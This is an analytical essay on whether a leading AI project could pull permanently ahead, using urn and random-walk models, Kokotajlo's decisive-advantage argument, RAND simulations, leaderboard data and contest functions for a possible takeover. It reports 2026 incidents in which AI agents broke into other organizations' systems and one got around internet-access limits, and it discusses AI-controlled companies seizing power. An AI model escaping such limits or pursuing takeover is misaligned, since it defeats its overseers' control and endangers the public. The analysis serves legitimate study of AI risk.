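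In a long series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how large the steps in innovation are. Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small gains spread over many people and firms, so a single project was unlikely to jump far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make an ordinary project overwhelmingly powerful, especially once its AI could improve itself.

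In terms of the urn, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about both the size of the steps, which determines how predictable the winner is, and the strength of the feedback, which determines whether anyone wins outright. In Yudkowsky's picture, the steps are large and the feedback is strong, so one project wins and luck strongly affects which one. In Hanson's picture, the steps are small and the feedback within a single project is weak, so no project takes everything. Small steps with strong feedback would also produce a runaway winner, but a fairly predictable one, since it would be the project with the best combination of size and fitness. With large steps and weak feedback, the lead would keep changing and no project would stay ahead for good. Evidence that AI progress is smooth would therefore not rule out a monopoly, but would mostly show that chance is unlikely to determine which project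 gets it.

The urn may also understate luck for large systems. It adds each unit by a separate draw, so the draws average out as a system grows. But a failed training run or a stolen model can set back a whole project, however large. Such shocks act like the volatility σ in geometric Brownian motion, and one can combine them with feedback.

While two nearly equal systems grow by a factor G, feedback multiplies the log-ratio R between them by G^(β−1). An early shock therefore gets amplified more than a late one. Adding up all the shocks gives the chance that the system with a starting log-ratio R0 wins:

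Φ( R0·√(2(β−1)) / s )

Here s is the standard deviation of the shocks to R while the systems grow 2.7-fold. A fitter system behaves as if it had an extra head start of ln(α1/α2)/(β−1), the same trade-off as in the table above.

For example, if σ = 0.5, the systems start out growing 2.7-fold a year, and shocks speed up along with growth, then s is about 0.71. In the table, the "better" system's rival is 10% less fit.

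| β | Better system wins from a level start | System with a 10% head start beats an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 55% |
| 2 | 58% | 58% |

At β = 1, the better system would win in the end. Stronger feedback ends the contest sooner, which leaves less time for quality to show, so the better system's chance of winning falls towards 50%. A 10% head start helps more as β rises, but it still gives only a 58% chance at β = 2. A project would need to be almost twice as large as an equally good rival to have a 90% chance. With σ = 0.16, the volatility of the Dow Jones index, the better system would win 98% of contests at β = 1.1 and 74% at β = 2. So even with strong feedback, whether quality or an early lead beats luck depends on the size of the shocks that hit one project but not its rivals.

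### What the urn leaves out

In Gottfried and Grosskinsky's urn, a system's weight depends only on its own size, so rivals can't learn from the leader. The systems also can't merge, attack each other, or slow down to make their products safer, and they never lose units.

Even with strong feedback, rivals in partly separate markets may each stay dominant in their own. Xia (2026), in *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement*, studies two urns that could stand for two national markets. With probability p, a new unit in either market depends on the worldwide totals, and otherwise only on the local ones. If p is above a critical value, one system is certain to dominate both markets. Below it, each market may keep its own winner. Stronger feedback can lower this critical value, even though it also entrenches local winners. At p = 31%, two separate winners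 are possible when the feedback strength β is 2.5 but not when it is 3. If American and Chinese AI projects mostly serve their own customers and rely on their own chips, a multipolar scenario could therefore persist under feedback that would produce a single winner in a shared market.

Income that doesn't depend on size also weakens feedback. Franchini describes a model of wealth in which agents receive part of each new unit as a fixed salary. If the salaries are equal and make up a fraction r of new wealth, equally able agents stay level as long as β·(1−r) is below 1. That requires salaries to make up more than half of new wealth at β = 2, but only just over 9% at β = 1.1. A government could have the same effect by dividing some funding evenly between its AI projects, and it wouldn't need to spend much when feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

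Real feedback may also not follow a power of size. In another model that Franchini reviews, each customer asks three earlier customers which of two products they use, and follows the majority with probability 7/8. Chance then decides which product leads, but the loser keeps about 21% of the market. Franchini also cites experiments by van de Rijt that measured how people respond to popularity by showing participants how many others had chosen each answer to a question. Popularity did attract some people, but less appealing options that were popular at first could still lose their lead.

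Finally, β may change during the contest. If it is 2 until the leader has grown tenfold and then drops to 1, a 10% head start grows to a twofold gap and stays there. If β instead stays at 2 until the leader has grown a thousandfold, the gap is 101-fold. If β later drops below 1, equally fit rivals drift back towards equal shares. Davidson describes something similar in the Forethought essay, where a country far ahead in technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to seize resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took control of the rest could make its dominance permanent, even if the feedback that produced it had stopped.

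## Does catching up cancel an early lead?

In Gottfried and Grosskinsky's urn and in the random walk with drift, a project that falls behind learns nothing from the project ahead. Real rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, buy its products and sometimes steal its models, and all of this narrows the gap. One extra term adds this to the random walk. In a short stretch of time dt, the log-ratio R now changes by

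dR = (d − κ·R)·dt + noise

where d is still A's growth edge, κ is the catch-up rate and the noise still comes from the volatility σ. If κ is 0.14, R halves every five years when nothing else happens. A twofold lead then shrinks to 1.4-fold after five years and 1.2-fold after ten.

### When gaps close

A's edge adds d to R every year, and catching up removes κ·R. These cancel at R = d/κ, so A's typical lead stops growing there. R fluctuates around that level with a standard deviation of σ/√κ, so in the long run A is ahead with probability Φ(d/(σ√κ)). The table gives examples with σ = 0.5.

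| R halves every | Typical lead, edge 0.1 | Better system ahead | Typical lead, edge 0.5 | Better system ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.2-fold | 78% | 1,400-fold | over 99% |
| 5 years | 2.1-fold | 70% | 37-fold | over 99% |
| 2 years | 1.3-fold | 63% | 4.2-fold | 96% |
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 59% | 2.1-fold | 89% |

Without catching up, a system with an edge of 0.1 has a 90% chance of being ahead after 82 years. If gaps halve every five years, its chance rises to 70% and stays there. Copying erases gains from quality as well as luck, so only the last several years of growth affect which system is ahead. Catching up limits the better system's lead, but the system can still dominate. With an edge of 0.5, it is typically 37 times as large as its rival, even with gaps halving every five years.

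The effect of luck fades at the same rate. If a lucky year makes B 1.65 times as large as it would have been, that factor falls to 1.28 after five years and 1.03 after twenty. But each system keeps having good and bad years, so two otherwise equal systems are rarely the same size. At any moment there is a 61% chance that one is at least twice as large as the other, though they will trade places many times over the decades.

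Catching up also needs time to work. In a two-year contest between rivals who start level, an edge of 0.1 gives the better system a 58% chance of being ahead, whether gaps halve every five years or never.

### When gaps widen by themselves

A negative κ makes gaps widen, as strong feedback does, and one system eventually pulls permanently ahead. At κ = −0.14, R doubles every five years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years and sixteenfold after ten.

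From a level start, the better system's chance of being the one that pulls away is Φ(d/(σ√|κ|)), the same formula as for closing gaps. With an edge of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it is again 70%. When gaps close, the better system leads 70% of the time, but when gaps widen, it has a 70% chance of winning permanently and the worse system has a 30% chance of doing so.

A shock at the start affects the final outcome twice as much as an equal shock five years later, and half of the variance in that outcome comes from the first two and a half years.

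The sign of κ depends on a balance between copying and feedback. Feedback multiplies R by G^(β−1) as the systems grow G-fold, so if c is the rate at which copying closes gaps and g is the rate at which both systems grow, then

κ = c − (β − 1)·g

Suppose β = 1.5, c = 0.14 and both systems grow by about 22% a year (g = 0.2). Then κ is 0.04, and gaps slowly close. If AI makes growth ten times faster but copying doesn't speed up, κ falls to −0.86, and gaps widen very fast. If copying also becomes ten times faster, κ rises to 0.4. So whether gaps close depends largely on whether copying speeds up as much as research does.

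### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that catching up would not cancel an early lead. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people think that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a gradual takeoff, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one could.

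Drawing on military history, he claimed that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in the past.

In his model, a project can reach such a lead without outpacing the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret discoveries. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers new ones fastest and its lead grows. Secrets can get out through leaks, spies and sales, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because humans and their institutions would still be involved. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project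 and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. He also thought investors would keep funding companies that lose money, so the leader wouldn't need to sell its best ideas.

A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a highway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. So even if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but not in time. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If it supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas, the distance grows only slightly, and the time between the cars shrinks a lot.

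Suppose the public pool contains 1,000 ideas and grows by 100 a year, and the leader has 300 secret ideas on top. A rival with no secrets would need three years of public progress to match the leader's current total. Once the pool contains 10,000 ideas and grows by 1,000 a year, the same 300 secrets amount to a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to be three years ahead. Its advantage in total ideas has also fallen from 30% to 3%. In terms of the random walk, a growing public pool acts like a positive κ.

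Kokotajlo concluded that if the leading project produces only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the 20th century. He described this as a strong force that automatically works against any project gaining a decisive advantage when many projects share the progress.

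He still predicted that a decisive advantage is more likely this time than in the past, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as AI research. He guessed that a single company would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pictured such a company, already controlled by its AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

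A reader asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." The distinction matters when the leader does most of its own research. If growth becomes ten times faster and the leader stays ten times as capable as its rival, its lead in time shrinks tenfold. If relative strength wins wars, the correction would make no difference in that case. The correction matters most when progress is mostly public, because the leader's relative strength then falls along with its lead in time.

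### Can a leader keep its advances to itself?

Davidson thinks the leader would find it hard to stop rivals from copying its technology, because, as he explains in the Forethought essay, it reveals a lot just by doing business. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that spends extra computing time on reasoning before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance rose with that time. Davidson believes that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train another AI on the answers of the AI they buy access to, or take apart the robots they buy. Theft may already be common. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI labs had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated their labs. This is secondhand, but it suggests that even the leader's secrets may not stay secret for long.

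Davidson's main reason to expect diffusion is economic. If the United States leads in AI, it will have an enormous amount of cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers will be elsewhere. American AIs would therefore teach workers in countries like Germany how to build better robots in their existing factories. If those robots build more robots, they will mostly do so where they are. Each new generation would start out spread around the world, which would make it very hard to keep the technology in one country.

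Who gets the profits depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several compete, the German companies that buy the AI could keep most of the gains instead. A close race among the leading country's own AI projects may therefore help other countries catch up.

The American government could ban sales abroad, but this would cut the companies' revenue, and they might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. A small group that seized power in a coup might make that effort, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks diffusion would be less of a problem for a single company, because it would be better coordinated than a country. He says he is more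 uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of his argument.

Hoarding also slows a system's growth, even when it preserves its lead, because the system gives up the income and resources that trade would have brought. Suppose A's output is 60 and B's is 40. If they trade and split the gains equally, each might gain 10, which leaves them at 70 and 50 and shrinks A's lead from 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. If A refuses and each grows by 10% alone, they end up at 66 and 44. A keeps its 1.5-fold lead but has 4 fewer units of output than it would have had with trade.

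But B may have other trading partners. If it gains 8 by trading with them, it reaches 48, and A's lead falls to less than 1.4-fold anyway. A would have been better off trading. Hoarding therefore helps only a system that can do without the others, or that can persuade them not to trade with B either.

### Simulating copying and feedback together

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a February report from the research organization RAND, models how these forces combine when a leading bloc of countries competes with a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback widens the leader's advantage so fast that the follower can no longer restore the balance. This corresponds to a negative κ.

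His model tracks four gaps between the blocs, all measured in logarithms like R. T is the gap in the quality of AI technology, D is the gap in how widely the blocs use AI, H is the gap in computing hardware and Y is the gap in income. In simplified notation, and leaving out the initial head start, the equations are

dT/dt = p·T + l·min(D, H)

dD/dt = q·T − u·D − b·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = m·Y − w·H

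The number p is negative if copying erodes the technology gap and positive if better AI helps build better AI. Large-scale use of AI also produces data and experience that improve the technology at a rate l, but only as far as there is hardware to run it. Better technology leads to wider use (q), the follower catches up in use (u), and a shortage of hardware slows the leader down (b). A richer bloc can buy more hardware (m), while the follower builds its own (w). If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap Y is T + D. The leader starts with a push in technology, use and hardware that lasts 3 to 24 months.

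A positive p is enough to make the gaps widen, but they can also widen without it. Suppose the technology gap and the gap in use would each close at 0.2 a year on their own. If l and q are both 0.25, the gaps reinforce each other and widen at 0.05 a year instead. Sytsma calls this mutual reinforcement the development flywheel.

The same can happen through hardware, when income pays for chips, chips allow wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would otherwise each close at a rate of 0.2 a year. If m is 0.1, roughly equivalent to spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, the loop outweighs catching up once l exceeds 0.2. If m is 0.05, l has to exceed 0.6. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader, who can afford to expand faster.

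Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with different values for these numbers. In about 20% of them, feedback was too weak to sustain a lead. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spends 10% of its income on hardware is spending ten times the follower's entire income. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but barely changed how often gaps widened at all, which depends on the strength of the feedback.

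Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive p. In 80 of the others, the hardware loop caused the gap, and in two the development flywheel did. According to a blog post about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with a positive p and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years. The medians leave out any run that would have reached the gap after year 20, so they understate how long the process takes.

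### What the percentages mean

These results mean that the leader in AI became a hundred times richer than its rival in 40% to 60% of the parameter combinations tested. They aren't the probability that this will happen, because they depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew p evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive, and a positive p always makes the gaps widen in his model. If the range had ended at 0.25, only 45% would have been positive.

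Some of the ranges have an empirical basis. For example, Sytsma based the rate at which gaps in AI use close partly on smartphone adoption, which took four years to go from 10% to 50%. But he says there is no precedent for l or q, which he drew between 0 and 1. The blog post also says that the results aren't calibrated forecasts.

The upper limit for p comes from an estimate of how much automated research could speed up progress in AI software. This progress is equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, or growth of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automation makes progress four times as fast, an increase of three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speedup remains as a lasting gap between the blocs. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about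 0.5.

This step produces a growth edge, the amount by which the log gap widens each year, but p multiplies the existing log gap. The two are equal only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. With a p of 0.5, the gap widens more slowly than the estimate implies when the lead is smaller than that, and faster when it is larger. At a hundredfold technology gap, it widens 4.6 times as fast. This probably makes extreme gaps more common in the simulations than the estimate supports.

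The model also assumes that copying is no easier when the follower is far behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became stronger as the gap grew, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size instead of widening forever.

### Acting early or acting hard

Sytsma then tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached that gap.

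| Policy | Runs with positive p | Runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

According to the blog post, weaker action taken early works better than stronger action taken late. This fits the runs with a positive p, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early and less often as the gap grew. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well there over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. The figures for these other runs come from only about 80 simulations.

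The poor results with a positive p may be due more to the small size of the policies than to any inability of intervention to work. Strong denial lowers p by 0.06, and the positive values of p range up to 0.5, so it can turn only about 12% of them negative, which almost exactly matches its success rate. The weak and medium versions lower p by 0.02 and 0.04, which would turn 4% and 8% negative, and they succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. A policy that lowered p by 0.25 would presumably have done much better, but such a policy may not exist.

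Sytsma varies the parameters between runs, but nothing random happens within a run, and he says that random breakthroughs might describe technological progress better. Since the leader starts ahead and both blocs follow the same equations, the follower can never overtake it without luck. In the random walk, the follower often overtakes the leader. Suppose the leader starts 30% ahead of an equally good rival, and R would double every five years without shocks. The leader always wins if there are no shocks, 73% of the time if σ = 0.16, the volatility of the Dow Jones index, and 58% of the time if σ = 0.5.

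## What do the leads seen in AI so far show about luck?

Overtaking never happens in Sytsma's simulations, but it is common among real AI companies. In July 2026 the research organization Epoch AI measured how long each model had led its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead one after another, for a median of about seven weeks.

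The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition. But Epoch counted models, and a company that replaces its own leading model is still ahead.

### Counting companies instead of models

Epoch AI's later list of record holders, dated September 1, 2026, includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that set records after GPT-4, and eight of those 12 replaced another OpenAI model. The lead passed between companies nine times. It changed hands a tenth time on September 3, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167 according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about 4.5 points above the record on the list.

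The table covers the period from February 29, 2024, when GPT-4 lost the lead, to the release of Astra.

| Company | Times it took the lead | Share of the time in the lead | Longest spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 73% | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 3 | 23% | 86 days |
| Google | 2 | 4% | 23 days |

A company typically kept the lead for 12 weeks, and OpenAI won it back within three months every time. Luck could produce this record even if OpenAI were no better than its rivals. If two identical systems each advance by a random walk, one of them leads at least 73% of the time in about 70% of contests.

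Most of the nine changes are also too small to be sure of. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a new record, but in eight of the nine cases the 90% ranges around the old and new leaders' scores overlap. The ninth change depends on the edition of the index. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, Epoch had recalculated the scores and it was 0.8 points behind. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data with somewhat different scores, counts 12 changes between companies.

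### How large the gaps are

The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. The next table uses that rate to convert each company's gap to the top score on September 1 into months.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
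| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Gaps are widest just after a company sets a record. Since September 2024, the median gap with the best rival at those moments has been 2.8 points, or a little over two months. The largest was 7.5 points, in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

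These index points can also be converted into the log-ratio R. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows 2.7-fold. By this estimate, Meta's best model is where Anthropic's would be with a third of the effective computing power. A tenfold gap in effective computing power would be 15 points, or about 13 months of progress, and nobody has been that far ahead since GPT-4 lost the lead.

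Models whose weights anyone can download are a little further back. Edwards and Emberson (Epoch AI, 2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that these models have lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Epoch estimated three months in October 2025. At the trend rate, 8 points would be almost seven months, so the table's conversion of points to months is rough and may make lags look too long. Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

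Other rankings also put the top companies close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other, so voters would prefer the highest-rated of the four to the lowest-rated only about 53% of the time.

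### Three explanations for frequent changes

The public lead may change because companies grow at nearly the same rate and luck moves them up and down, or because they copy each other quickly. It may also change only because they release models on different dates, while the order of the companies in research stays the same.

Release dates could do this even if two companies, A and B, progressed at the same steady pace of 14 points a year. If each releases a model every six months, and B releases three months after A, the public lead changes every three months by 3.5 points, although neither company is ever ahead in its research. The nine real changes look much like this example, coming about 15 weeks apart on average with a median margin of 2 points. Release dates can also keep one company in the lead most of the time. If A releases every two months and B every six, at unrelated times, A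 leads about 83% of the time.

But this explanation doesn't fit Anthropic. Between June 2024 and June 2026 it released nine models that were each its best so far, but none took the lead, and they fell short by up to 4 points. A new model normally beats a rival's older one, so if Anthropic's research had been level with the leader's, several of the nine should have come out on top. The leader, usually OpenAI, was therefore probably ahead by a small but real margin. Part of that margin may come from OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing on each answer and set several of the records.

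If luck alone moved the companies, with no copying, the gaps between them should tend to widen over time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public scores, compared every half-year from March 2024 to September 2026, give a rough idea of the size of the shocks. The gap typically changed by about 3 points in half a year, which corresponds to a volatility σ of about 0.5, the same as the invented value in the earlier examples. This estimate is probably too high, because errors in the scores and the timing of releases could cause much of the movement.

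With σ at 0.5, the gap between the two should typically have grown to about 7 points over those two and a half years, but Anthropic was 0.3 points ahead at the start and 0.8 at the end. A random walk would end that close to a tie about one time in twelve. One pair of companies is weak evidence, but it suggests that many of the ups and downs cancel out instead of building up.

Copying would make large leads shrink quickly, and o1's lead is the best test of this. When OpenAI released o1, Anthropic's best model was 8.4 points behind. Ten weeks later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 0.9 points behind. But it was Anthropic's first improvement on its best model in four months, and four months of ordinary progress would account for nearly 5 of the 7.5 points it gained, while the rest could be copying or luck.

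The wider pattern points more clearly to diffusion. OpenAI introduced the first two reasoning models, one of them o1, in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own. Progress at the frontier sped up from 6 points a year among ordinary models to 14 among reasoning models. One company's breakthrough became a gain for the whole field within half a year, though rivals may already have been working on the same idea, in which case it spread without much copying.

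Release dates alone therefore don't explain the record, and neither do large shocks that never fade. We can't tell from the scores whether companies stay close together because they catch up fast or because the shocks were small all along. If the shocks are small, even a modest growth edge will soon decide who leads, but if catching up keeps the companies close, a lead could start to last as soon as copying slows down.

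### Is feedback visible yet?

Strong feedback should make progress at the frontier speed up and the gaps between companies widen. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, but this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Since September 2024 the records have followed a straight line, which means ordinary compounding because the index tracks the logarithm of effective computing power. Epoch's trend, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90% range from 162 to 171, and Astra scored 167. The gaps haven't widened. The median gap just after a record was 2.4 points in both 2025 and the first half of 2026.

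Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
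- how much a gain of one index point raises research effort
- how much the index rises when algorithms improve, which is the 6.5 from above

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. A rough calculation from engineers' reported speed-ups gives 9% per point since coding agents came out. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. A product of 1 corresponds to β = 1 for algorithms, below which relative gaps don't widen by themselves.

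The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists a higher estimate of progress in algorithms, tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold is higher than 15%. In a note published by METR (2026), which tests AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, they call the calibration very loose and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

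The calculation also leaves out that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already at work within companies. It could make β greater than 1 for a company's growth as a whole, even if AI's help with research isn't enough to do so on its own.

Feedback could also come in short bursts. Suppose AI can improve the steps that use half of a model's computation, but not the rest. Even if AI cut the first half to zero, total efficiency would only double. That would equal about 4.5 points, or four months of progress. The first company to get such a burst would gain a lead of about four months and then slow down again.

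Even strong feedback from better AI would leave little trace in two years of scores if improvements took a year to make research faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its description of the feedback, along with how much research gains from better AI and how quickly further improvements get harder.

Evidence from inside the companies suggests stronger effects, but most of it is self-reported. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that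 coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence. Reviewing a risk report from February, it found that a survey of how staff used the models showed little about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

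### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their training after their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks in August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

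The August pauses didn't visibly change who leads, although The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would have only that effect. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress amount to about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI took the lead when it released Astra, six days after restarting the large run. Both companies also paused at about the same time, so part of the delay cancelled out.

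The next pause affected only OpenAI. On September 20 one of its agents got around limits on internet access, and the company then paused all other training and tool use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

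The lead did change that month on another index, run by Artificial Analysis. R&D World reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was on top at the beginning of September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra level with it on September 9, at about 40% of the cost per task. By the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, according to its page on Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, too soon after the incident for OpenAI's pause to have caused the change. The pause may still help Anthropic keep the lead. If it stopped all progress at OpenAI, the company would miss out on 2.8 points, the median gap after a record, in about ten weeks.

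A pause like this is only partly luck. More capable agents are probably better at getting out of their test environments, so the companies with the strongest models may have to stop more often. Pauses would then help rivals catch up, acting more like diffusion than like random shocks. A few pauses at two companies aren't enough to tell whether this is happening.

### Leads inside companies

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and it dates a lead from the model's release. This can hide a long lead. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI made o3 public on December 20, 2024, but the version that Epoch scored came out on April 16, 2025. In between, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro and held it for 16 days. If the December version of o3 was as good as the later one, OpenAI never lost the lead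 that spring, and its time at the top lasted from September 2024 to November 2025, longer than GPT-4's.

Something similar may have happened with Anthropic in 2026. In April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software by itself, and its partners were using the model before the public could. In June, 21 large organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch's July data list an early version of Mythos without a score. The index ranked OpenAI first for most of that spring, although Anthropic may have been ahead at finding security flaws.

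Unreleased models matter most for feedback, because a company can use its best AI for research long before it sells it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a company's internal lead is growing while the public scores stay close.

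## Would the largest system be able to take over?

An AI that becomes larger than any rival, whether in public or inside its company, still has to beat those rivals if they resist. Its chance of doing so depends on how much its size advantage helps in a conflict.

### From a lead to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use contest functions, formulas that turn the relative strength of rivals into each one's chance of winning. In a common version, a system with resources x beats a system with resources y with probability

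x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m sets how decisive an advantage is. At m = 0, both sides have a 50% chance whatever their resources. At m = 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total. The table shows how quickly this changes as m rises.

| m | A wins with 55 units against 45 | A wins with twice B's resources | Lead A needs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 67% | 9-fold |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 3-fold |
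| 5 | 73% | 97% | 1.55-fold |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.12-fold |

To see what m means, suppose a war consists of separate battles, A has a 55% chance of winning each one, and the side with more victories wins the war. A single battle corresponds to m = 1. With 37 battles, A wins the war 73% of the time, the same as at m = 5. With about 440 battles, A wins 98% of the time, the same as at m = 20. The larger side is therefore more likely to win a long war than one decided by a single strike.

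The formula also equals 1/(1 + e^(−m·R)), where R is the log-ratio, so a fight acts like one last random shock to R, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/m. If σ = 0.5, growth takes six and a half years to add that much randomness at m = 1, three months at m = 5 and six days at m = 20. At m = 20, the system that is ahead when the fight starts will therefore almost always win, whether it got ahead through quality or luck.

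Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar formula for two states that compete to build superintelligence. The leader gets there first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/u))

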